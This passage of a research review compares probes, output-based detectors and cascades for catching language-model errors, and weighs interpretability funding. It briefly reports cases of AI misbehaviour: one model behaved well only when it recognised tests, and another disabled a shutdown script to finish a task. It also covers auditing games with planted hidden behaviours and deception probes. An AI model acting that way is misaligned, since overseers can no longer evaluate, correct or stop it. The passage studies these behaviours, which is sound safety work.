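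Other studies also found that probes lose more accuracy when the new data differs more from their training data. In *HACK* (2025), changing only the style of the prompt on TriviaQA reduced a probe's performance by less than 5%. In *ICR Probe* (2025), the detector's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% on datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 10.2% for Azaria and Mitchell's probe and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. Mrykhin and Malykh found larger losses when they moved probes between trivia, mathematics and medical exams, and Orgad and colleagues also found larger losses in their tests. An operator can't estimate the loss from the original AUROC, because the same probe scored 0.84 on cities and 0.56 on GSM8K.

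### Whether output-based detectors lose less

An output-based detector that needs no training can't overfit a training set, so it should lose less accuracy on new data. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) supports this. On data from outside the training domain, a score based on the model's confidence beat a probe on the hidden states. According to the paper, the probe is exposed to unfamiliar patterns across the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while the confidence score reduces those numbers to a measure of how closely the hidden state matches the tokens the model could write next.

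However, a detector that loses accuracy on new data can still be the better choice if its initial lead was large enough. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on new datasets than probes trained on those datasets, but still scored 20 to 30 points higher than detectors based on token probabilities. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

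Output-based detectors that require training can lose more accuracy on new data than probes do. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but it did worse than the probe on most of the new factual questions and scored below 0.5 on simple arithmetic. It had presumably learned which trivia topics a model is weak on. Whether a detector is trained therefore matters more here than whether it uses hidden states or outputs.

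Even an untrained detector's accuracy can vary from task to task, as token entropy's did between school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Stated confidence varied less in the table above, but only because it was weak on every task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested no output-based detector on new data, so their results can't show whether such detectors stay accurate there.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, combine a probe with extra generation to improve transfer. After the model answers, they continue the conversation with follow-up prompts until there are 20 replies, and score each reply with Azaria and Mitchell's probe. The final score is the sharpest bend in that sequence:

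SpikeScore = max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

where Sₖ is the probe's score for reply k. If three successive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the bend is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2, whereas three equal scores give 0. They reason that a model is more likely to contradict itself in a conversation that began with a false answer. On unfamiliar datasets, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high for hallucinated answers as for true ones, and Deng and colleagues report better transfer than other detectors achieved. But the method needs both hidden states and 19 extra replies, so it gives up the probe's main cost advantage.

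### The cost of a new domain

When a probe stops working in a new domain, retraining it on labels from that domain can often fix it, and the published label counts look small. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did reasonably well on each dataset, including GSM8K, when trained on that dataset. They got robust results with 160 labelled answers, and with 2,560 they matched the results from their full training set of 48,540. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

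These counts come from datasets in which errors are common. Half of the TruthfulQA answers were wrong, so 250 labels included about 125 errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, finding 125 errors requires labelling about 2,500 randomly chosen answers, which costs $2,500 at the price of $1 per label assumed earlier.

The operator also needs labels to check the detector. Suppose it catches 70% of errors, and the operator wants to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. With n wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is

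1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

which falls to 0.10 when n is 81. At an error rate of 5%, that requires about 1,620 labelled answers. An output-based detector needs the same check, so the extra cost of the probe is the 2,500 training labels.

In the earlier comparison with five extra samples, the probe recovered its additional set-up cost of 15,000 dollars after 30 million answers. If the operator adds four domains and each needs 2,500 new training labels, the additional cost rises to 25,000 dollars and the break-even point to 50 million answers. SpikeScore might not need new training labels, but its 19 replies of 200 tokens cost 0.0019 dollars per answer at the earlier price. It is therefore cheaper than retraining the probe for a new domain only if that domain produces fewer than about 1.3 million answers.

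Using a probe on a separate model that reads the answers can avoid some retraining when the answering model changes, but not when the subject matter changes. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested such probes on four models in *Grounding Probes*, using answers based on retrieved documents. On all four, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than the AUROC from asking the same model directly. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also found that probes built on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by other models.

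Labelling the 1,620 validation answers before retraining also lets an operator test the old probe and the output-based detector on the same sample. If the new questions resemble the old ones, as questions about cities resemble trivia questions, the old probe may pass, and the operator saves the 2,500 dollars that retraining would cost. If it fails, the operator can use the sample's errors, about 81 of them, towards a new training set, but would then need fresh answers for the final test.

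## Using a probe to decide when to run a costlier check

Even if a probe is too inaccurate to rely on alone, an operator can use it to select answers for a more expensive check. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe scores every answer and a judging model or a person checks only a few. Most of the evidence that cascades save money comes from studies of detecting harmful or high-stakes requests, where the check requires different knowledge than it does for errors.

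### How a cascade works

The probe scores every answer. The software then passes some answers to the judge, either those that score above a threshold or those with middling scores, where the probe is unsure. For these answers, the judge's verdict replaces the probe's score, or the software averages the two. All other answers keep the probe's score. The expected cost per answer is

cost = c_probe + k × c_judge

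where k is the share of answers passed on. If a judge call costs one cent, judging 10,000 answers costs 100 dollars, and passing on 10% of them costs 10 dollars plus the cost of the probe. Making the probe cheaper hardly matters. If it costs a thousandth as much as the judge, the total is 10.1% of the cost of judging everything, and if it costs a millionth as much, the total is 10.0001%. The saving depends on how small k can be before the cascade misses too many errors.

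Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and the operator sends the judge the 1,000 with the highest probe scores. Of these, 350 are wrong and 650 are right. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers it reads and 4% of the right ones.

| | Judge reads all 10,000 | Judge reads 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of judging | $100 | $10 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 280 |
| False alarms | 380 | 26 |

The other 150 wrong answers never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge would catch only 350 of the 500.

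If a person reviews each flag for a dollar, the cascade saves 90 dollars in judging and 474 in reviewing compared with judging everything, but it misses 120 more errors. It is therefore better only if an uncaught error does less than 4.70 dollars of harm. At the 10 dollars per error assumed earlier, judging everything would be better by 636 dollars, and passing more than 10% to the judge might be better still.

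The operator can also let the probe flag the highest-scoring answers without running the judge. This frees judge calls for lower-scoring answers, including some errors that the cascade would otherwise miss. The cascade still misses errors with very low scores.

### Cascades for harmful and high-stakes requests

Three studies of cascades that begin with a probe are about detecting dangerous or sensitive requests, not wrong answers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) covers conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., Anthropic, 2025) covers prompts seeking help with biological weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) covers prompts seeking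 help with cyberattacks.

| Study | Judge | Cases passed on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama and Gemma models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Nearest the median probe score | Often the same AUROC at a half to a third of the judge's cost |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Largest model in the study, trained as a classifier | Above a threshold | Cost cut more than tenfold with little loss |
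| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 models | Between two thresholds | Lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost |

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations from Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states. They used synthetic conversations for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, which GPT-4o had labelled. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models prompted to classify the conversations did better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

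The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs. This comparison excludes training and assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model is already processing the conversation, so getting its hidden states takes no extra computation.

Most of that advantage disappears in a cascade. To match the AUROC of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge, the cascade had to send it 40% of the cases, so the cost fell by a factor of only 2.5. But cascades could be more accurate than either component alone, even when the judge was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the probe and the judge made different mistakes. However, no cascade beat the strongest judge, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

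Their rule, which sends cases with scores near the median to the judge, would work badly for detecting errors. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the probe was probably least sure near the median. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the median answer is almost certainly right, and the rule would waste most of the judge calls. An operator looking for errors should instead send the judge answers that score near the threshold for flagging.

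Cunningham and colleagues used a probe that scores every token of a prompt, smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the highest value. On its own, the probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% of the main model's computation. The cascade treats every prompt below the probe's threshold as harmless, so the judge can't correct the probe's misses. Even so, some cascades slightly outperformed the judge alone, probably because the probe filtered out many harmless prompts that the judge would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones.

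The tenfold saving is approximate, because Anthropic keeps the actual costs confidential. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, so a tenfold saving means passing fewer than 9.9% of harmless prompts to the costlier check. They ignored the cost of checking harmful prompts, because these are rare in real traffic. Errors are more common, so the cost of checking them matters more. If a probe passes on 9.9% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, an error rate of 5% raises the share of all answers passed on to 12.9%, and the saving falls to a factor of less than eight. At an error rate of 20%, the factor is less than five.

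They also did not test the probe against attackers who try to fool it. This omission matters less for ordinary errors, because a model does not normally write wrong answers to evade a detector.

Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for a simple linear probe. They claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their main results table lists that probe's error as 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%).

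The cascade's advantage over Flash is uncertain because most of their confidence intervals overlap. The plotted results also come from trying many thresholds on the test data, so the lowest error may partly reflect luck.

The reported cost is hard to reconcile with the share of prompts passed on. The error was lowest when 8% of prompts went to Flash, although an appendix also gives 3%. If all prompts cost the same to judge, 8% would mean about a twelfth of Flash's cost rather than the reported fiftieth. The cost and the share may come from different thresholds, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been unusually short for a test set in which some prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

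The long prompts also showed a risk of relying on a probe's confidence. The simple linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks placed in very long ones, while the chosen probe missed 3%. The cascade passes a case to the judge only if the probe's score falls within a certain range, so the judge cannot correct the confident errors that a probe can make on unfamiliar data.

### A cascade for mathematical errors

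*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea directly on wrong answers. Its detector, LiLaVe, reads Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at five layers for the last 16 tokens of a solution. A classifier made of many small decision trees scores each of these 80 states, and the average score is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Each detector was trained on about 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems.

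The comparison includes two verifiers, which are 8-billion-parameter language models that other researchers trained to judge solutions, using more than 250,000 examples. The table gives the AUROC.

| Problems | LiLaVe | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworked GSM8K problems) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
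| GSM-Symbolic with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe beat both simple output-based detectors on all five sets and the better of the two verifiers on two of them. The comparison with the verifiers somewhat favours LiLaVe because it was trained on Llama's own solutions to similar problems, while the verifiers were trained on solutions from other models. None of the detectors compared was based on agreement between repeated answers.

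In the cascade, Llama writes one solution, and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is below a threshold, Llama writes n more, and the cascade returns the most common final answer. With 1,000 problems, 200 low scores and n = 16, Llama writes 4,200 solutions, compared with 16,000 if it writes 16 for every problem. On the linear equations and GSM-Symbolic, the cascade was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same number of solutions, over a wide range of such numbers. Piotrowski and colleagues plotted results for several thresholds and values of n on the test problems, so an operator who has to choose these settings in advance may get worse results.

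Voting can't correct self-consistent errors, because the extra solutions repeat them. Piotrowski and colleagues also tried telling the model that its solution was wrong and asking for a new one, much as Sun and colleagues did for single arithmetic steps. Doing this for every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model replaced many right answers with wrong ones. Doing it only for low-scoring solutions raised accuracy substantially on the linear equations and the harder GSM-Symbolic problems, and slightly on the other two sets. These gains again depend on using the best threshold for each test set.

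LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Scoring with LiLaVe is therefore about 350 times faster, provided the hidden states are already available. Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that LiLaVe makes the whole process, including writing the solutions, at most twice as fast when the verifier and the answering model are of similar size. They also note that extracting the hidden states can slow generation considerably.

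Like the probes in the previous section, LiLaVe transferred unevenly between kinds of problem. A version trained on GSM8K scored 0.84 on competition problems, but one trained on competition problems scored only 0.53 on linear equations.

### Whether the savings carry over to errors

A cascade can save money without reading hidden states, because perplexity or another cheap output-based detector could also choose which answers get the costlier check. Piotrowski and colleagues did not test a cascade based on token probabilities. LiLaVe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.21 higher than that of token probabilities, so it would probably choose better, but only that improvement is a benefit of reading hidden states.

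In the example with 10,000 answers, suppose that perplexity sends 300 wrong answers to the judge and the probe sends 350, with the same limit of 1,000 judge calls. Using the probe then catches 40 more errors. At the values assumed earlier, the probe recovers its set-up cost after 3.75 million answers.

The savings also depend on how much the mistakes of the probe and the judge overlap. Suppose the cascade flags an answer only if the probe gives it a high score and the judge also flags it. The cascade then removes most false alarms if the probe and the judge raise them on different right answers. In the example, the number of false alarms could range from zero, if the two never flag the same right answer, to 380, if the probe flags every right answer that the judge would flag.

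Overlap has the opposite effect on errors. The judge misses 100 of the 500 wrong answers. The cascade catches 350 errors if the probe also misses all 100, but only 250 if the probe passes them all on. If the cascade passes on only cases where the probe's score is inconclusive, the judge has to be reliable on those cases. Both may be unreliable on hard questions, and the judge's verdict then adds little.

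Judging an answer may also require knowledge that the judge lacks. A judge can often identify a request for help with a cyberattack from its wording, but it can't determine from wording alone whether a company was founded in 1998 or 1999. Different models also share some self-consistent errors, so a judge of about the same size as the answering model may accept false answers that the probe correctly flagged.

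For such questions, the costlier check could be a search for relevant documents, a stronger model or a person. Each raises c_judge, which makes a small k more valuable. If a person charges a dollar per answer, passing on 10% of 10,000 answers instead of all of them saves 9,000 dollars, compared with a saving of 90 dollars with the one-cent judge.

New kinds of questions can also change the cost. If they raise the probe's scores, a fixed threshold might send 30% of answers to the judge instead of 10%, which triples the cost of judging. McKenzie and colleagues suggest tracking recent scores and choosing cases by rank, which keeps the share sent to the judge constant. The share of errors caught can still change, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of the answers that the judge never sees. In the example, these 9,000 answers contain 150 errors, so a sample of 600 would include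 only about ten.

### Probes as the costlier check

The costlier check can also be a probe, applied to the hidden states of a judging model. Getting a verdict from the judge already requires running it on the question and answer, so the probe would add almost no computation.

Rathmayr and colleagues found that such probes did better than asking the same models for a verdict. The probes trained on 15,090 labelled responses, whereas the models got one untested prompt without examples, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap. The result still suggests that an operator who already has labels should try a probe before paying for a larger judge.

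Piotrowski and colleagues also tested LiLaVe on solutions generated by a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, by passing them through Llama. Detectors that used Llama's hidden states scored 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for detectors that used Phi's own.

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a cascade in which a trained text classifier scores every response and a probe on another model rescores the uncertain ones. Compared with the text classifier alone, the cascade raised the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 but lowered the F1 score by 0.026 to 0.042. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. The rescored responses were on a different scale from the rest, so no single threshold suited both groups. Separate thresholds might avoid this problem.

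Averaging the two scores for every response worked better. With the largest model, it raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924 and the F1 score from 0.792 to 0.820, although the researchers chose the weights on the test data. Averaging takes more computation than the cascade because both detectors have to process every response. But with the smallest model, the probe took only 60 milliseconds per response, compared with 81 for the text classifier, and averaging still reached an AUROC of 0.915. An operator has little reason to limit such a fast second check to selected responses.

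## What the results imply for interpretability research priorities

An operator choosing a detector compares the methods that exist today. Funders and laboratories use the same results to choose which research to pay for, but their money buys improvements that may arrive later, may fail, and may help many operators at once. A rough estimate of a project's value is

value = p × G × N × V − C

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, and G is the number of extra errors per answer that detectors would catch if it does. N is the number of answers to which operators apply the result, V is the value of catching one error, and C is the project's cost.

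A method's present performance affects the formula only as evidence about p and G, so a method that loses today can still be worth funding. The case for funding it is strongest when researchers know why it loses and have already fixed part of the problem, or when successive versions keep improving on the task itself. SAEs have a mixed record. Further training on chat data closed about half of their gap to the ordinary probe in the test on harmful requests, but eight designs published over fourteen months did not significantly improve results on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks.

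### Why Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs

Smith and colleagues could not directly check whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make some ordinary task easier. They chose detecting harmful requests as the test task. Even an SAE classifier that performed almost as well as the probe would have encouraged them, provided it worked differently.

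That failed test alone would not have changed Smith and colleagues' plans. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. The few clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns used to search text). If SAEs were a large step forward, they argued, successes should have been easier to find. They thought the field's heavy investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability. As that became less likely, they suspected that the field was investing too much.

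They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in datasets. For future SAE research, they recommended studying why SAEs fail on practical tasks and looking for cheaper ways to train them, rather than slightly improving how accurately they reconstruct hidden states. The company continued its SAE work and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The team explained its wider change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared around the time its leader gave a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Its focused projects now start from a theory of how the work could help make advanced AI safe. The team uses that theory to identify a problem that has to be solved, then chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for the problem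 on present models. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that read only text. The team thinks it learned about SAEs too slowly in 2024 because it measured how accurately and sparsely they copied hidden states. Nobody knew how to use a smaller copying error to predict what an SAE would be useful for.

Kantamneni and colleagues drew a similar lesson after repeatedly finding that SAEs looked better at first, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared against stronger baselines. They concluded that practical tasks are the main way to learn whether a method works, and that more work on SAEs in their present form needs successful applications to justify it. They allowed that more ambitious versions may still be worth pursuing, since some scientific advances take years to become useful.

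*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates the approach with two investigations. In the first, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. Using the model's internals helped here, but SAEs did no better than this simple form of steering. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt specified that shutdown did, the model always complied, so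 the team did not need to examine its hidden states.

Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team Is Hiring* states that, in applied work, the team should choose a different problem if a technique that uses internals can't beat a baseline such as changing the system prompt. By that rule, recalling catalogue numbers is a poor task for research on error detection, because hidden states added almost nothing there, and factual errors that a model repeats are a better one.

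### Objections to judging research by tasks

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on the team's post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but expects that too many researchers already prefer such work.

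*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that some researchers want a complete account of how models compute because they think partial understanding can't rule out hidden dangerous behaviour. This argument is weaker for ordinary errors, because an operator can benefit from a detector that misses some of them.

Error detection is also closer to its real goal than most proxy tasks are to theirs, because a wrong date in a test set is the same kind of mistake an operator wants to catch in use. The metric can still mislead, as it did on HaluEval because of the wording of its ready-made answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

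### What SAEs might do better than probes

Comparisons that use labelled data inherently favour ordinary probes over SAEs. An SAE computes its latents from the hidden state, so they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. With enough labels, a good classifier on the hidden state should therefore do at least as well as one on the latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, use this point to explain the negative results, but it explains only some of them. SAEs could still have outperformed probes on scarce or misleading data by making the right pattern easier to learn, but the results of those tests were negative too.

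Peng and colleagues mainly argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. A researcher picks latents that predict an outcome, has a language model describe them, and treats each description as a hypothesis. For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 answers wrong, and one latent that predicts errors has the description "unit conversions". The researcher marks every answer that involves a conversion and finds 400, of which 60 (15%) are wrong, compared with 4.6% of the other answers.

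This count no longer depends on the SAE, so an unreliable latent wastes some time but does not corrupt the result. But the researcher needs new answers for the final check, because some latents in a large dictionary will match the errors by chance.

The best evidence for this use comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which looked for features of news headlines that predict how many readers engage. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. But the SAE used text embeddings, not the hidden states of a model that had written the headlines. Google DeepMind describes a similar study that ran Grok-4's replies through open models, applied SAEs, and found that Grok-4 is unusually cautious. An operator could search a closed model's answers for patterns of error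 in the same way. These studies support using SAEs to analyse text, but give little reason to export the answering model's hidden states.

An obvious black-box baseline is a language model that reads the wrong answers and proposes patterns. Google DeepMind used language models this way to search Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts for odd behaviour, with some success. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same dataset flaws with ordinary probes as with SAEs, but existing SAE software made the work considerably easier. They suggest that SAEs might work better than other methods when people have to investigate many things in a short time.

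SAEs could also save money by explaining flags to reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewing 1,300 flags per 10,000 answers cost $1,300. If explanations cut the time per flag by 20%, they would save $260, far more than the $5 cost of five extra samples of every answer. To show this saving, researchers would have to time reviewers with and without the explanations and check that reviewers who have them still catch as many errors.

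### If outputs become less informative

Internal methods would be more valuable if a model's outputs became a worse guide to its errors. This has already happened to some extent, since repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind expects outputs to become an even worse guide. Researchers now learn a lot from the reasoning that models write before answering, but changes in training could make this text less reliable, and future models may reason in vectors instead of words.

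That is a forecast about future models, and the same change would make interpretability harder. Google DeepMind notes that most mechanistic methods focus on the computation behind a single token and do not carry over to long reasoning. Some output-based detectors would also keep working, because a model that reasons in vectors would still write its final answer in words, and an operator could sample several answers and compare them.

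### Internal tools in model audits

Laboratories also audit models for hidden goals and other unwanted behaviour, and several groups tested in 2026 whether internal tools help. A common test is the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a secret behaviour and an auditor, often an AI agent, tries to discover it. A tool's uplift is how much better the auditor does with the tool than without it, the same idea as conditional gain. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an agent a default set of tools and then adds an internal one, such as an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's hidden states.

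Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes four improvements to the training, but they made the oracles only marginally more capable. Oracles are also difficult to evaluate because they may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and answer from that. A correct answer then doesn't show that the oracle found anything a reader of the text would have missed.

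An oracle can also miss information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained oracles on hidden states from models that had learned to conceal a particular word, and the oracles developed blind spots for the concepts they were supposed to reveal.

Simpler tools have sometimes done better. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study that used activations to detect planted deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests could miss. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with how researchers trained the model and may not carry over to natural ones. Ordinary errors are natural behaviour, so the audits are weak evidence either way about error detection.

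### The cost of validation

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that people who use internal tools without understanding the model only postpone the effort, because they must later show that the tool works. Its main example is a probe for deception, which developers can train on a few examples and which may generalise surprisingly well in tests. But a deceptive model's text can look honest, so people may be unable to label enough real cases to measure how many the probe misses. The essay accepts probes for jailbreaks because people can recognise jailbreaks from the text.

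Most errors discussed here are more like jailbreaks than hidden deception. A person can check a date against a reference work without knowing the model's hidden states. Validation is still expensive, since it took about 1,620 labelled answers for each new domain in the earlier example, but it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. The objection applies more strongly to questions whose answers nobody can check, such as unsolved research problems.

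A mechanistic explanation would also need validation. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023, another found that explanation incomplete in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains more generally that if researchers find a circuit (a group of model components) whose output matches a behaviour, other circuits could still produce the same behaviour.

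Validation would cost less if researchers understood a probe well enough to predict which domains it would fail in before anyone labelled an answer. Testing costs 1,620 dollars per domain, so predictions reliable enough to replace it in ten domains would save an operator 16,200 dollars.

### What a study should report

Researchers seeking further investment should compare their method with an output-based detector tuned just as carefully, and report how much their method improves detection when added to that detector, with a confidence interval. On the same multiple-choice questions, hidden states looked about nine times as valuable when the baseline left out token probabilities and repeated answers. If the method uses an SAE, the baseline should also include an ordinary probe with the same labels and layers, which the comparison for *HalluSAE* lacked.

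Researchers should report the cost of labels, engineering and review as well as computation, and the number of answers over which an operator would spread that cost. They should also test on at least one subject absent from the training data, and state how many new labels they needed for it.

Researchers should also choose the task before the method. If they search for a task that suits their tool, they will probably find one, but it may be a narrow one, such as recognising regular expressions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows researchers on exploratory projects to choose a proxy task that fits what they have already found. This is a reasonable way to develop ideas, but a funder should then ask for a second test on a task fixed in advance.

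The same standard can apply to discovering patterns in a model's errors. The baseline is a language model that reads the same wrong answers, and the gain is the number of patterns that only the SAE found and that hold on new answers.

### A funding choice with numbers

Barez and colleagues recommend that investors estimate how much safety mechanistic interpretability would add, compared with other uses of the same resources, before investing heavily in it. Suppose a funder has two $300,000 proposals, one to build better SAEs for detecting errors and the other to use SAEs to discover unknown patterns of error. Operators would apply the results to 200 million answers, of which 5% are wrong, and each extra error caught or prevented is worth $1. These figures are all assumptions.

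The team behind the detection proposal already has a working method. Its apparent value depends on the comparison:

| Comparison for the present method | Extra errors caught per 10,000 answers | Value over 200 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Against stated confidence | 150 | $3,000,000 |
| Against a tuned output-based detector | 40 | $800,000 |
| Added to that detector and an ordinary probe | 4 | $80,000 |
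| The same, on a new subject | 1 | $20,000 |

The grant would pay for an improvement on this method. Suppose success would raise the number of extra errors it catches from 4 to 30 per 10,000 answers on the subjects that operators need. The additional 26 errors would be worth 520,000 dollars, so the chance of success must be above 58% (300,000 / 520,000) to justify the grant's cost of 300,000 dollars. A chance that high is hard to defend after eight designs without significant progress.

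If the discovery project succeeds, the SAE finds patterns that a language model misses, and fixing them prevents 30 errors per 10,000 answers. Preventing these errors is worth 600,000 dollars, so the project needs a 50% chance of success to break even. If the funder puts the chance at 20%, paying for the whole project has an expected loss of 180,000 dollars.

A pilot could still be worthwhile. For 30,000 dollars, researchers could give an SAE and a language model the same wrong answers and check on new answers which patterns hold. If the pilot reliably showed whether the full project would succeed, the funder would pay for the rest only when it would, and the expected value would be

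0.2 × (600,000 − 300,000) − 30,000 = 30,000 dollars

For the detection proposal, an equally reliable pilot at the same price and a 10% chance of success would give

0.1 × (520,000 − 300,000) − 30,000 = −8,000 dollars

On these estimates, the funder should pay for the discovery pilot and reject the detection pilot. The margin is small, though. The detection pilot would be worth 3,000 dollars if its chance of success were 15%, and the discovery pilot would only break even if its chance were 10%.
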